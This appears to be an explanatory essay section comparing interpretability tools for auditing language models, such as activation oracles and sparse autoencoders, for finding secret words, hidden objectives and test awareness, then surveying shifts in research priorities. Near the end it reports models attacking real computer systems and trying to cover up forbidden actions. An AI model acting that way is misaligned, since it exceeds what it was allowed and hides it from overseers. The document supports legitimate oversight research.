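An activation oracle lets an auditor ask a question about a model's activations, such as "What is the secret word?", instead of reading a list of features and working out what they have in common. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles for four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Its prompt contains the layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question. At each placeholder $i$, the researchers add an activation $u_i$ from the other model to the oracle's own activation $h_i$:

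$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{u_i}{\|u_i\|}.$$

The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as $h_i$, so the oracle can also accept a difference between two activations, which might otherwise be far too small or too large.

Training uses three kinds of questions with known answers. The first kind asks about instructions the examined model received, such as what tone to use. The second kind asks yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. The third kind asks for up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the ones whose activations the oracle receives. Researchers can produce unlimited questions of the third kind from any text.

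Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle on about a million examples, or 65 million tokens. For Llama 3.3 70B, this took 90 GPU-hours, about half the earlier estimate for training a one-layer dictionary of 65,536 features on 40 billion tokens. The oracle needs little training because it starts with everything the language model learned in its own training.

They then tried the oracles on models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to keep secrets. On the secret-word models, which have 9 billion parameters, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On the 70-billion-parameter model that obeys encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier white-box method 52%. Sparse autoencoders had been the best white-box tool for finding the user's gender, and the oracle beat them too. But on one of the three tasks, a black-box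 method did better than the oracle.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on the original model and applied it to these fine-tuned versions without further training, so an auditor can reuse an oracle much as they would a dictionary. Given the difference in activations between a model before and after it learned to give risky advice, the oracle also identified the subject about as well as the method of Minder and colleagues, which needed around 100 trial runs to tune its steering strength.

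In another experiment, the researchers taught models facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle only the activations from "My name is" followed by a person's name. Oracles for the open-weight models correctly answered about 14% of questions about details such as the person's favourite food or sport, compared with 5% for models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%, but its training differed from the others' in several ways, so the gap doesn't show that oracles work better on models of a particular size.

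### Describing activations without a question

A natural language autoencoder learns only from how well its second model can rebuild an activation from the first model's description, so it doesn't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use reinforcement learning because a written description consists of separate words, and ordinary gradients can't pass through them.

This training suits the search for an unknown objective better than the oracle's does. An oracle learns to report the kinds of facts people have thought to ask about, but the descriptions have to cover whatever helps rebuild the activation, even if nobody has asked about it. That may be part of why agents with this tool did better in the Haiku game than agents with a sparse autoencoder, which won less than 3% of the time without access to the training data.

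The comparison between oracles and sparse autoencoders is less clear. In AuditBench, oracles were among the strongest white-box tools, but they helped agents little on the hardest models to audit. The secret-keeping tests also use narrow questions, and the researchers chose the better of two prompts for each one. An auditor with no idea of the objective wouldn't know which prompt worked better.

Both translators take more compute to use than a sparse autoencoder. A model the size of Llama 3.3 70B performs about 140 billion operations for each token it writes, so a 500-token description takes

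$$500 \times 1.4 \times 10^{11} = 7 \times 10^{13}$$

operations. To find the active features in the same activation, a dictionary of 65,536 features needs about $2 \times 8{,}192 \times 65{,}536 \approx 1.1 \times 10^9$, or roughly 65,000 times fewer. Even a dictionary of 16.8 million features needs about 250 times fewer. An oracle's short answers fall somewhere in between. A sensible auditor might therefore use a dictionary to scan every token and a translator to examine the few that look odd, although the dictionary could overlook the important ones.

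### When the translator makes things up

In one case, a natural language autoencoder described a text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it didn't. Researchers can catch this kind of mistake by checking the transcript, but they can't check descriptions of the model's internal reasoning that way, and those are the descriptions an auditor most wants.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful. Suppose a description contains four true details and one false one. If the second copy ignores the false detail when it rebuilds the activation, the reconstruction error is the same with or without it, so training does little to remove it. An auditor could delete a suspicious sentence and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. If it doesn't, the sentence probably adds nothing, though a worse reconstruction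 wouldn't prove the sentence is true.

Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrong and give an answer even when they have little basis for one, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. An auditor could ask the same question about activations from many different prompts. The right answer should come up most often if the wrong ones vary, but if the oracle keeps making the same mistake, repeating the question will make the auditor more confident in a wrong answer.

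A subtler problem is text inversion, in which the translator reconstructs the text the model was reading and answers from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that this makes oracles hard to evaluate, since they can match a "true" oracle without reading anything beyond the text. Text inversion can't explain success on the secret word or the fictional people, because those answers weren't in the text, but it could explain some of the apparent awareness of tests. The blackmail scenario looks contrived to most readers, so a translator that reconstructed it from the activations might describe it as contrived even if the audited model hadn't represented it that way.

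The rate of less than 1% in real conversations doesn't settle this, because most real conversations don't look contrived. Evidence from independent methods is more convincing. Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes in the descriptions rather than relying on single claims, and try to confirm what they find by varying prompts or using other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders can help with confirmation even if they are worse at finding the objective. For example, if a description refers to a reward model, the auditor can look for a matching feature and steer with it.

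*Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes training on better conversations and on text the model wrote, using activations from several layers. The paper predicts that the largest gains will come from a better training task that doesn't need human-written answers. Such a task might make oracles more like natural language autoencoders, but it wouldn't by itself stop them from making things up.

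### Where the effort should go

Researchers disagree about how much effort sparse autoencoders and full explanations of circuits still deserve. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where it can measure progress now. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and thinks it learned too little, because it was reducing reconstruction error without knowing how low the error had to be for the autoencoders to be useful. The team learned more from poor results on tasks such as classification.

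The team says that nothing failed when researchers scaled sparse autoencoders to frontier models, and model size wasn't its main complaint. But reconstruction error shows no sign of going away, and models can compensate when a researcher switches off one part, which makes causal tests hard to interpret. Most existing techniques are also poorly suited to long reasoning and repeated tool use, which the behaviours that matter most today tend to involve.

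The team now recommends choosing a "proxy task", a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for a future one, and trying the simplest methods first. One of its examples is finding the hidden goal of a model organism. It still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, including a hidden goal, but not useful enough to justify the work the field had put into them. Timing also matters to its argument, because the team wants its research to pay off within about ten years and particularly values work that would help if artificial general intelligence arrived within two to five.

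The case for this approach is strong when an auditor has a particular suspicion. The Sonnet 4.5 researchers needed only one vector and a very incomplete understanding of the model. Partial understanding helps less when an auditor wants to conclude that a model has no hidden objective, because the objective could be in the part that nobody understands. The DeepMind team regards full reverse engineering as one bet among several, but thinks that another researcher would usually do more good elsewhere.

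Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. The team had long aimed mainly to break networks into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes catching misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. The team also does basic research on how models think and generalise.

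One reason Lindsey gives is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people may catch less by reading what they do write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Another reason is that models have actually misbehaved, for instance by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. When Anthropic investigates such an incident, it needs to know what influenced the model's decision, and it can't wait for a complete theory of the network.

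In its June notes, Anthropic still calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool for describing safety-relevant behaviour, and the turn-averaged version is an attempt to make them easier to use. One reason to keep them is that researchers can check the explanations they help produce. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle gives an answer without showing how it got there, whereas researchers can combine features into an explanation and test each step. That is a considerable advantage for an auditor who has to persuade other people that a model is dangerous.

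Nick Cammarata of Goodfire is more optimistic about explaining whole networks, but wants to do it without dictionaries. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts grew from one concept into neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

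Each neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative directions in which it can be active. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. If these estimates hold up, interpreting larger models may not require ever larger dictionaries, because people can already interpret the poles directly.

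That would remove most of the training cost, but neurons may not be specific enough. In ordinary dense models, Shabalin and Piotrowski found almost no neurons that picked out specific two-word phrases, while transcoder features often did. Cammarata found that image models with less capacity had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car. A neuron can respond to a single understandable concept and still be too general to distinguish an interest in reward models from an interest in machine learning.

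Outside researchers also can't check whether the results carry over to the leading companies' private models, as testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. OpenAI may be interested in finding out, since The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that it discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

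The unexplained 2% to 4% still leaves an auditor a lot to search. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or about 3.3 million poles at two per neuron, so between 65,000 and 130,000 poles would remain unexplained. An objective could also be spread over many neurons whose individual functions look harmless.
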